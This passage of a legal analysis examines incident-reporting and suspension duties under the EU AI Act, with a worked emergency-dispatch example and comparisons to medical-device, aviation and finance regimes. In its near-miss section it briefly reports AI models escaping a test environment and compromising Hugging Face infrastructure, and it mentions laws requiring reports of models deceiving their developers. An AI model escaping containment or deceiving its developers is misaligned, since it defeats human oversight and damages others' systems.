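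**Property and the environment.** Damage to property is serious if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price and leaves the owner unable to use the property for its purpose. The Commission would also consider cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, it refers to existing EU directives, whose criteria are how widespread, lasting and reversible the damage is.

### When a person made the final decision

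Most high-risk systems advise people, so they usually cause harm through a decision that a person makes. Under the Commission's test, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. One of its examples is an AI system that misreads a medical image, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A hospital therefore cannot avoid reporting by pointing out that a doctor made the final decision.

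But the Commission would exclude harm due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. It would still include harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a hospital uses adult fracture software on children and a child suffers serious harm as a result, the hospital must probably report it, because such misuse is easy to foresee.

Much depends on which errors count as unexpected. A doctor's acceptance of a wrong AI reading is hardly unexpected, because Article 14 requires providers to design for automation bias, and in the knee-scan experiment a wrong AI diagnosis often changed a clinician's correct answer. The Commission's medical-imaging example would make little sense if ordinary overreliance fell outside the definition. A clerk's mistake in attaching one patient's scan to another patient's file is a better candidate for exclusion, although even that may be foreseeable if the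 screen makes the files easy to confuse.

The provider has an interest in calling a failure user error. The deployer may also prefer to treat it as an employee's own mistake rather than open its procedures to an authority. Telling the two kinds of error apart may take an investigation, so a deployer that is unsure should report first.

### Whom to tell, and how quickly

Article 26(5) requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. There is an importer only if the provider is based outside the EU.

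The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. Neither the Act nor the draft requires the deployer to wait for the provider's reply before contacting the others, so it can write to the authority minutes after telephoning the provider.

The provider must then send its own report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 73, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, it must do so immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits:

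- 15 days for most serious incidents;
- 10 days if a person has died, with the duty to report starting as soon as the provider suspects a link;
- 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

If the provider does not yet know enough, it may file an incomplete report on time and complete it later.

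These limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The more plausible reading is that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to file the report itself. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for whoever files an incomplete report, and in the Commission's summary, the provider's limits run from the provider's own awareness. The phrase could also mean that the provider's time limit starts when the deployer becomes aware, so a hospital that didn't tell its supplier about an incident for 15 days would put the supplier in breach. Providers would be wise to plan for this stricter reading.

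After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. A provider must therefore tell the authorities before releasing an urgent fix, but it does not need their permission.

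The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the provider's report, and it must also notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Since July 2026, these bodies have obtained the relevant documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So a supermarket chain that reports a biased CV tool may later have to answer an equality body's questions.

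If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The Commission would treat a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The Commission does not say whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer. Such an acknowledgement should not count, because it does not show that anyone will investigate.

The deployer must then submit the full report within the provider's time limits and investigate the incident. But it cannot examine a model it did not build. Realistically, it can save the logs, reconstruct the affected cases, record which software version was running and tell the authority what it could not find out.

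### Systems with lighter reporting duties

Some systems are already subject to other reporting laws, so the Act limits what their providers must report under Article 73. The table combines the Act's rules with the Commission's draft interpretation of them.

| AI system | What the provider must report under Article 73 | Other reporting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device, or its safety component | Rights infringements only | EU medical device law |
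| Annex III system from a provider with an equivalent duty elsewhere | Rights infringements only | In the draft, laws on critical infrastructure and finance |
| Lift, toy or other product in Annex I, Section A | Every serious incident | The product's own law may require a second report |
| Car, aircraft, ship or other product in Annex I, Section B | Nothing | The sector's own rules |

The draft still lists machinery in Section A, although the 2026 amendment moved it to Section B. More exemptions may follow, because recital 5 of the Digital Omnibus envisages the Commission limiting particular AI Act duties for Section A products where product law protects people equally well.

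The Commission's treatment of critical infrastructure is open to question. Article 73(9) covers Annex III systems whose *providers* are subject to an equivalent reporting duty, but the Commission reasons from the sector. Because water and electricity companies must report significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, the Commission concludes that only rights infringements need an Article 73 report for AI systems used to run such infrastructure.

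But the water company is usually the deployer. The software firm that sold it a pump controller may have no duty under NIS2, and in that case the exemption in Article 73(9) does not fit the firm. The Commission's reading would also leave the Act's rule on irreversible infrastructure disruption with little to cover. In the same draft, the Commission says that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with its exemption.

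The draft makes a similar unsupported assumption about credit-scoring and insurance systems. Financial firms report major IT incidents under DORA, the EU's law on their digital resilience, but a vendor that sells a scoring model to a bank is not necessarily a financial firm.

### Do the exemptions cover deployers too?

Article 26(5) requires deployers to report any serious incident. Its only exception lets law-enforcement authorities withhold sensitive operational data, but they must still report the incident. For example, if face-recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong person, who is badly injured during the arrest, the force must report that the software failed. It may leave out details that could jeopardise a prosecution.

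It is debatable whether the exemptions in Article 73 apply to other deployers. The article is about the provider's report, so its exemptions arguably leave the deployer's separate duty untouched. But paragraphs 9 and 10 limit "the notification of serious incidents" without specifying whose. Their purpose is to prevent duplicate reports, which applies to hospitals and banks as much as to their suppliers. The Commission seems to favour applying the exemptions to deployers when it discusses banks and central-government bodies, many of which will be deployers.

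A hospital should tell the manufacturer about every serious incident involving an AI medical device. Article 26(5) requires it, and the manufacturer may need the information for its own report under medical device law. It is less certain that the hospital must also inform the AI authority about a death that medical device law already covers. Read literally, Article 26(5) requires this, so the hospital should notify the authority as well until a court or the final guidance decides otherwise. If the hospital cannot reach the manufacturer and takes over its duties under Article 73, the limits in that article apply to the fuller report.

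### A death after a downgraded emergency call

Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls. Suppose a regional ambulance service uses one to rank calls by urgency. It bought the software through a distributor, and the provider first sold that model in January 2028, so Article 26 applies. The software is not a medical device, and neither the provider nor the ambulance service has an equivalent reporting duty under another law. After an update, the software starts giving chest-pain calls a lower priority.

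| Time | What happens | What the ambulance service owes |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 1 March 2028, 10:00 | A dispatcher notices that the software has downgraded six chest-pain calls in one shift | Suspend the software. Inform the provider or distributor, and the authority, of the risk without undue delay |
| Friday 3 March, 10:00 | The service's doctors conclude that one of the callers probably died because the ambulance came late | Report a serious incident within 24 hours: to the provider first, then to the distributor and the authority |
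| Friday, 10:30 | The service contacts the provider, then the distributor and the authority a few minutes later | Nothing further for the moment |
| Saturday 4 March, 10:30 | The provider has not answered | Take over the provider's duties: file the Article 73 report immediately and investigate |
| Monday 13 March | Ten days have passed since the service learned of the death | Last day for the report, which may still be incomplete |

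On Wednesday the service knows of no harm, so it has no serious incident to report. But it should find out that day what happened to the six callers. If one of them needed a longer hospital stay because the ambulance was late, the 24 hours would start then.

A reasonable likelihood that the software caused a serious incident is enough to trigger the duty to report under Article 73, and for a death, a suspicion is enough, so the service does not need proof by Friday. The ten-day limit is a maximum, so once the service has taken over the provider's duties on Saturday, it should file a short initial report that weekend. The formal report under Article 73 also matters because it starts the authority's seven-day period, which a deployer's ordinary notice under Article 26(5) may not do.

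Suppose the provider opens its email on Monday 6 March. Its ten-day deadline is 16 March if counted from its own awareness, but 13 March if counted from the ambulance service's. The Act does not specify whether the service can now hand reporting back to the provider. The sensible course is for the service to keep its report on file and for the provider to add the technical cause. The provider must inform the authorities before installing a corrected version, because the update could make the fault harder to reconstruct.

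The example also exposes a possible gap in the exemptions. Suppose the call centre belongs to a central-government body that must report incidents under NIS2. The Commission would then require the body to report only rights infringements under the AI Act, "insofar as" it must report under NIS2. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A classifier that runs normally but makes bad judgements arguably compromises none of these. If the exemption applied to the whole body, the body might not have to report the death under either law. The exemption should therefore apply only to incidents that the other law covers, which also fits the word "equivalent" in Article 73(9).

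If the ambulance service failed to report, it would breach Article 26. Article 99(4) of the Act sets the maximum fine for such a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Should the provider hear first?

Perez objects that deployers must inform the provider first, even though the provider has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping its system running. He also criticises the Act for setting the order of notification without requiring anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. He proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time.

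The need to tell the provider quickly does not justify making the authority wait, because notifying both at once would not slow the provider down. The provider may be the only organisation that can warn every other ambulance service using the software or withdraw the faulty update that afternoon, while the authority would first have to understand the problem.

The present order need not cause much delay either, since the deployer can contact both the provider and the authority within minutes. Any conversation with the provider before the deployer contacts the authority matters more. The provider might suggest that the dispatchers had entered the symptoms wrongly. If the Commission keeps its exclusion for unexpected user errors, that suggestion would give the ambulance service a legal reason not to report. A service that depends on the provider for technical support might accept the explanation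 too readily, and the authority would never learn that anyone had raised the question.

Simultaneous reporting would prevent this with almost no downside. The authority would receive some reports that turned out to be user error, but it could close those cases. Other parts of the Act already work without putting the provider first. A deployer that reports a risk, rather than a serious incident, has no prescribed order to follow. According to Osborne Clarke, the authority may suspend a company's real-world test of a system after any third party reports a serious incident. It is odd to give the provider priority only when an incident has already caused grave harm.

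Deployers can get most of the benefit under the existing rule by preparing the notices to the provider and the authority together, and sending the second immediately after the first. They should also refuse contract terms that require the vendor's approval before they contact an authority.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a dispatcher notices that the software has downgraded a heart attack and sends an ambulance anyway, and the patient recovers fully, none of the four harms has occurred and there is no serious incident. The Commission acknowledges that the Act does not require reports of mere "incidents" and contrasts this with the terminology of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard".

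This omission fits poorly with the first purpose the Commission gives for reporting, which is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Near misses are often the earliest warning, and they are easier to investigate than deaths because everyone involved can still explain what happened.

The duty to report risks covers some near misses. If the near miss gives the ambulance service reason to consider that the software may be dangerous even when used as instructed, the service must inform the authority, even if no one has been hurt. But a single near miss may seem to fall within the error rate that the provider disclosed. Twenty ambulance services might each see one such case and report nothing, although the twenty cases together would reveal a fault. The provider could connect the cases if the services told it about them, but Article 26(5) requires them to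 pass on such information only "where relevant".

Laws outside the EU show that a legal definition of a reportable incident can include dangerous events that cause no harm. Perez describes laws in California and New York that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report a model's attempt to deceive them if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe follows. These laws cover a much narrower set of companies than the AI Act's high-risk rules. Neither specifies what the receiving agency must do with a report, whereas the AI Act gives the authority seven days to take measures.

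The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, have drawn a related criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office under Article 55. The case involved no deployer of a high-risk system, so it offers little evidence of how Article 26 will work.

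According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents occurred and where the EU was affected.

Voluntary reporting of near misses could help with high-risk systems too, but other deployers would learn from it only if someone shared the results. Perez notes that the EU has no public register of AI incidents. Under-reporting in medicine suggests that a wider definition of "serious incident" would not ensure that people report them.

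### Are the thresholds too high?

Companies and critics want different things from the definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of its terms are undefined or vague, which makes it hard to build reporting procedures. Clearer terms would help, but the threshold for reporting could still be too high.

The clearest example is the requirement that infrastructure disruption be irreversible, though the Act imposes it and the Commission cannot remove it. Operators elsewhere could still learn a great deal from a failure that cuts off a region's water for three days but leaves no lasting damage. Other laws may require the water company to report the disruption, but those reports may focus on the interrupted service, while an AI authority needs to know why the software failed.

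The Commission itself added the large-scale test for rights infringements, so the test could still change. In its favour, the Act's term for the whole category is "serious incidents", and the Commission warns that without a filter, authorities would receive reports that require no action. The worry about volume is reasonable, because many national authorities are still getting started. If a bank scored 200,000 loan applicants a year and its system unlawfully disadvantaged 1% of them, reporting each case separately would produce 2,000 reports from that bank alone.

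Yet lawmakers attached "serious" to the other harms and left it out for rights, which suggests that they wanted a lower threshold for rights. One of the Commission's own examples also fits poorly with the large-scale test. It describes a person who is wrongly labelled unreliable by a credit-scoring system and is therefore denied a loan. The example is meant to illustrate indirect causation rather than scale, but it would not normally be reportable under that test.

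Deployers can reasonably group similar cases into one report to avoid overwhelming authorities, but they should still disclose the pattern. The bank could send a single report that describes the fault, estimates how many applicants it affected and explains what the bank has done.

A test based on scale is particularly hard for deployers to apply. A small employer might find that its CV-screening tool has unfairly rejected six women, but it cannot tell whether the tool has done the same to thousands of women at other companies. If every employer waits for evidence of large-scale harm, the provider and the authority may never receive the reports that would show how widespread the harm is.

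This uncertainty could also lead similar organisations to make different decisions about the same fault. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how anyone can assess seriousness uniformly when that assessment determines whether reporting starts.

The Commission could keep its filter and avoid much of this problem by applying the large-scale test to the fault rather than to the number of cases at one deployer. The employer would then ask whether the tool is likely to treat women the same way wherever companies use it. Six cases would be enough to report if the cause is a rule built into the model, but might not be if the cause is a setting the employer chose for a single vacancy.

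## Comparable duties in medicine, aviation and finance

Hospitals, airlines and trading firms have had to report failures or stop faulty equipment for years. Their rules differ from Article 26 mainly in who has the duty, how they treat near misses, and whether they protect people who report.

### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as originally adopted, places the duty to report on manufacturers. They must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act's limits for providers follow the same pattern.

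But device law requires more reports than the AI Act. Device law's definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so a manufacturer must report some near misses. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. Article 88 also requires a report when minor incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and could alter the balance of benefit and risk. If twenty hospitals each told the maker of scan-reading software about one harmless error, the maker would have to check whether the total was abnormal.

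The two laws also treat user error differently. The European Commission notes in its draft guidance on AI incidents that device law counts "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident. If a confusing screen leads a nurse to open the wrong patient's result, the manufacturer cannot dismiss the event as the nurse's mistake.

Hospitals have no general duty to report under the regulation. Article 87(10) only requires member states to "encourage and enable" health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the authorities. National law can go further. Germany, for example, requires professional users of devices to report without delay.

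When a hospital reports an incident with a medical device to the authority, the authority must make sure the manufacturer knows about it. If the manufacturer thinks the incident is not serious, it must explain why, and the authority can reject the explanation and demand a full report. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, although one would help when, for example, an ambulance service's software supplier blames the dispatchers for an incident.

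The manufacturer is also mainly responsible for halting a dangerous device. It may recall the device or change its software, and it must send users a public safety notice that explains the danger and what they should do. Articles 87 to 89 do not require a hospital to stop using a device that its own evidence suggests is dangerous. Article 26 will therefore add a new duty for hospitals when it starts to apply to AI medical devices in August 2028.

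The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), intended to simplify device law, would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I if adopted. Article 26 does not apply to products in Section B, so hospitals would lose the duty to suspend use of most AI devices unless device law introduced one.

Voluntary reporting can produce very few reports. In *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues (2023) counted 85 reports from health professionals between 2012 and 2021, with no more than 17 in any year. They rated 61% of the reports "unqualified", the lowest of their five grades. Yet about two-thirds of the reports made a real difference to the manufacturer's monitoring, and some led directly to corrective action.

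### The American duty on hospitals

The United States requires both manufacturers and hospitals to report harm linked to medical devices. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital that suspects a device played a part in a death must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page. For a serious injury, it must tell only the manufacturer, or the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not. The hospital must also send the FDA a yearly summary.

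Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals may report such malfunctions but do not have to. For example, if a radiologist catches a tumour that the software missed, the hospital does not have to report the error, and the manufacturer's duty begins only if somebody tells it about the error.

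The American reporting rule does not specify who in a hospital may take a device out of use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a November speech by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce an AI tool. The article distinguishes the authority to override a result immediately, to suspend use across a unit and to approve a return to service, and it suggests testing the arrangements in drills. European deployers could divide authority the same way, since Article 26 leaves all three decisions to them.

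### How many device problems go unreported

Before American hospitals had a duty to report problems with medical devices, the FDA heard about almost none of them. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony from the office that audits the government for Congress, described a study of ten hospitals in which the FDA knew of less than 1% of the problems. Congress created a reporting duty for hospitals in 1990.

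Despite the duty, 12 of the 17 hospitals the FDA inspected in late 2015 had failed to report deaths or injuries properly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. Massachusetts General Hospital filed two reports of deaths 10 and 18 months late. The FDA had chosen hospitals where it already knew of safety problems, so the failure rate elsewhere may have been lower. But the official in charge thought these hospitals were not unusual, and said that staff often did not know the rules. The agency published the violations and planned no further action against the hospitals.

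Hospitals can also fail to record harm in their own systems, so no one considers reporting it externally. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department traced known cases of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals' own systems had missed half of them, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report.

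If both rates applied to the same events, only about one in six would reach an authority (0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17). This estimate is rough at best, because with only 15 events the reporting rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 62%, and because the studies covered all kinds of harm, not specifically harm from devices. Still, it shows why Article 26(5)'s duty to report "identified" incidents achieves little unless the organisation is good at identifying them.

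Surveys of health professionals also suggest that incidents involving medical devices are under-reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled results from several thousand people and estimated that 45% had encountered harm or a similar event involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. The individual surveys varied widely, and the two estimates come from partly different sets of studies.

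Manufacturers report far more, but often late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within the 30-day limit. The headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports is too high because it includes about 685,000 with missing or invalid dates. Among the reports with usable dates, 84% were on time and about 600,000 were late. These included 1,004 deaths, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the total.

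The FDA has had more success with a smaller group of hospitals. Its MedSun network, started in 2002, gives member hospitals a secure reporting system and tells them what it learns from their reports. GAO's updated web page for *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compares 0.045 reports per hospital before MedSun with about 7.5 per hospital per year within it. Part of this difference must reflect the kind of hospital that joins such a network, and the page gives no period for the first figure. But MedSun reports have often been the FDA's first sign of a problem. According to an FDA (2026) newsletter, the network now has more than 300 sites, a small fraction of American hospitals.

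Feedback probably explains some of MedSun's success. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025), in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, interviewed 31 people at hospitals, device companies and the health ministry in Israel, where the law on medical devices is not yet in effect. Many said they rarely learned what had happened to a report, which made them less willing to file another. Managers' attitudes could encourage or suppress reporting, and nurses generally reported more than doctors.

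The interviews also showed that disagreement about causes was an obstacle. When the cause was unclear, hospital staff tended to blame the device and companies tended to blame the user. Company employees complained that hospitals gave them incomplete accounts and sometimes threw the device away before anyone could examine it. Some companies had trained their staff to listen for casual remarks that might reveal an incident. An AI provider would face similar difficulties if a deployer deleted its logs or could not say which version of the software was running.

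### What the reports reveal about AI devices

The FDA's database of device reports, MAUDE, is a poor guide to how safe AI devices are. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most concerned a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose. The makers of these devices may be more careful about reporting than others. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device.

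The reports also left out the facts most useful for investigating AI. None recorded where the event happened, which an investigator needs to know because an AI tool can work well at one hospital and badly at another. In addition, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The database has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but drift and bias do not fit neatly into any of them. The existing categories can also mislead, as the set contained two reports of deaths, but the reporter did not think the device was responsible in either case.

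Comparing reports with recalls helps show how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and published safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

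Reports still gave some indication of which devices had recalls. Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one source, 27% had a recall, ten times the rate among the rest. Some of this overlap is automatic, since a safety notice may announce the recall itself. Problems with how people used a device were the type most often linked to recalls. This supports counting foreseeable user errors as incidents, as device law does.

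Of 266 reports on machine-learning devices cited in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. The American rule does not require hospitals to report near misses, so the 4% figure is a poor measure of how often they happen.

A report of serious harm may not show whether AI contributed to it. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices that use AI. Some concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that its AI contributed to their injuries, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Resolving that dispute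 requires logs and an investigation, because the reports in the database are too brief.

To gather better evidence, ECRI has expanded its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure AI devices' performance over time in real hospitals, although Schabacker gave no timetable. Such measurement could catch faults that no individual clinician would notice or report.

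### Aviation: a duty on individuals, with protection

Regulation (EU) 376/2014 places the first duty to report on individuals in listed safety roles, such as pilots in command, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and ground handlers. They must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority.

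Occurrences include events that "could endanger" an aircraft or a person if nobody corrected them, so the mandatory system covers many near misses. An air traffic controller who notices that two aircraft have come too close and separates them safely must still report it. Anyone may also use a voluntary channel to report hazards not on the mandatory list.

The employer must analyse the reports it receives. If it identifies an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority its preliminary findings within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. It must also, where appropriate, tell staff what it has changed, which addresses the complaint in the Israeli interviews that reports go unanswered.

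The regulation combines the individual duty to report with just culture. Employers may not penalise staff because of a report they made, or one that mentions them, except for wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must adopt internal rules for applying this principle after consulting staff representatives. Authorities should also not prosecute unintentional breaches they learn about only through a report, but national criminal law takes precedence. Pilots and controllers therefore cannot be sure that an honest report will never contribute to a prosecution.

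Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report encourages reporting. In 2001 it introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group. The law also made reporting compulsory, but a penalty for not reporting is unlikely to have produced so many candid reports on its own.

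In the United States, pilots can voluntarily report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976. These reports can reveal recurring hazards, but they can't be used to measure how common each hazard is, because people choose what to report.

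Fear of blame persists in aviation. In a 2016 study, Reader, Parand and Kirwan surveyed more than 7,000 European pilots and found that those on atypical contracts, such as agency hires, viewed safety culture less favourably. Pilots whose next contract depends on the airline's goodwill may doubt a promise of fair treatment, even if the law backs it. The same may be true of AI overseers, many of whom will be agency workers or contractors.

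Aviation also has clear rules about who may stop a flight or ground a fleet. The pilot in command has final authority over the flight. A minimum equipment list specifies which items may be out of order at departure and for how long, so the crew need not negotiate with managers about every fault. Regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after its second fatal crash. American regulators let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and the airlines had retrained their pilots.

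Good reporting rules did not prevent that second crash. Such rules make it more likely that somebody receives the warning signs in time, but a manufacturer or regulator must still interpret those signs correctly and act on them, and the AI Act depends on this too.

### Finance: stopping an algorithm within seconds

Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms in the EU that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Their compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it.

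The 2012 loss at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, shows why traders need such a function and why it may not be enough. The following account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once controlled an old function, and that function was still present on the missed server. When customers' orders arrived, the old function kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled them. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

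Before the market opened that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, the technology team looked for the cause while the system was still trading. The team then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight had no adequate procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system before investigating.

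A button that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have been of limited help to Knight, because the faulty server was completing trades almost immediately and would have kept sending new orders. Knight needed to cut the server's connection to the market, much as an employer can halt an AI recruitment agent by revoking its access to email.

The European rules therefore require safeguards in addition to the kill function. Firms need limits that block excessive orders before they reach the market, and monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This requirement is more specific than anything in Article 26 because it provides an automatic trigger and identifies who decides on the restart.

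Detailed rules can still fail if people learn to ignore warnings. In May 2022, when Britain still applied the EU trading rules it had kept after Brexit, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The human check failed, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the trader had been able to dismiss a long pop-up list of warnings without reading all of it.

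### Staged reports from banks and insurers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires EU financial firms to report major IT incidents in stages. A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice and normally a final one within a month after that. Standard templates and a glossary specify the contents of each report, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidance.

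Staged reporting suits incidents whose cause takes time to find. The four-hour limit lets a supervisor warn other banks, while the final report can explain what happened. The AI Act also permits an incomplete first report but sets no timetable for completing it.

Like NIS2, DORA defines an incident by its effect on the security of IT systems, so discrimination against women by a credit-scoring model that is running normally would probably not qualify, though Article 26 covers harms like this.

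DORA also lets firms voluntarily notify supervisors of significant cyber threats that have not yet caused damage. As a last resort, a supervisor can require a bank to suspend a service it buys from a critical technology supplier. The bank remains responsible for halting its other systems, and DORA lets it decide which employee may do so.

### AI in US federal agencies

The closest American parallel to Article 26 is memorandum M-25-21, an instruction to government agencies issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Systems used for national security are exempt.

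Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must safely discontinue a system that does not meet these requirements. For example, a benefits agency that had never tested its fraud-detection software would have to switch it off even if nobody had found a fault.

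This trigger differs from the one in Article 26(5), where a deployer must suspend use because it has reason to consider the system dangerous. An auditor can check fairly easily whether an agency has done an impact assessment, but deciding whether a gap in rejection rates amounts to an unreasonable risk is much harder. A system can still go wrong after satisfying every procedural requirement, so a deployer would do well to apply both tests.

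The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. The agency therefore largely decides whether its own system must stop.

The duty is also easy to postpone. An earlier memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to adopt similar practices by December 2024 or stop using the systems, though it allowed extensions. M-25-21 replaced it and effectively moved the deadline to April 2026. OMB can change the rules without Congress because neither memorandum is a statute. Perez notes that Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws mostly require reports, assessments or disclosure.

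### How Article 26 compares

The table sets out the main duties in each regime. Several have further rules for special cases.

| Regime | Who must report | First report | Who halts use | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Immediately for a serious incident | Deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk | Only if they suggest such a risk |
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer, and hospitals where national law requires it | Manufacturer: 2, 10 or 15 days | Mainly the manufacturer or authority | Manufacturer must report serious ones |
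| US medical devices | Hospital and manufacturer | Hospital: 10 working days | Mainly the manufacturer or FDA | Manufacturer must report dangerous malfunctions; hospitals may |
| EU aviation | People in listed roles, then their employer | 72 hours for each | Pilot for a flight, authority for a fleet | Mandatory and voluntary channels |
| EU algorithmic trading | No incident report under Article 12 | None | Firm, with some automatic stops | Internal alerts only |
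| EU finance, DORA | Financial firm | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness | Mainly the firm | Voluntary notice of cyber threats |
| US agencies, M-25-21 | Agency reports waivers to OMB | No incident deadline | Agency must discontinue a non-compliant system | No separate channel |

The most important thing the AI Act lacks is a channel for reporting near misses. Aviation law requires reports of many dangerous events that hurt nobody, and medical device law requires manufacturers to report such events. National authorities could open a voluntary channel themselves without any change to the Act's definition of a serious incident. They would need enough staff to analyse the reports and give useful feedback.

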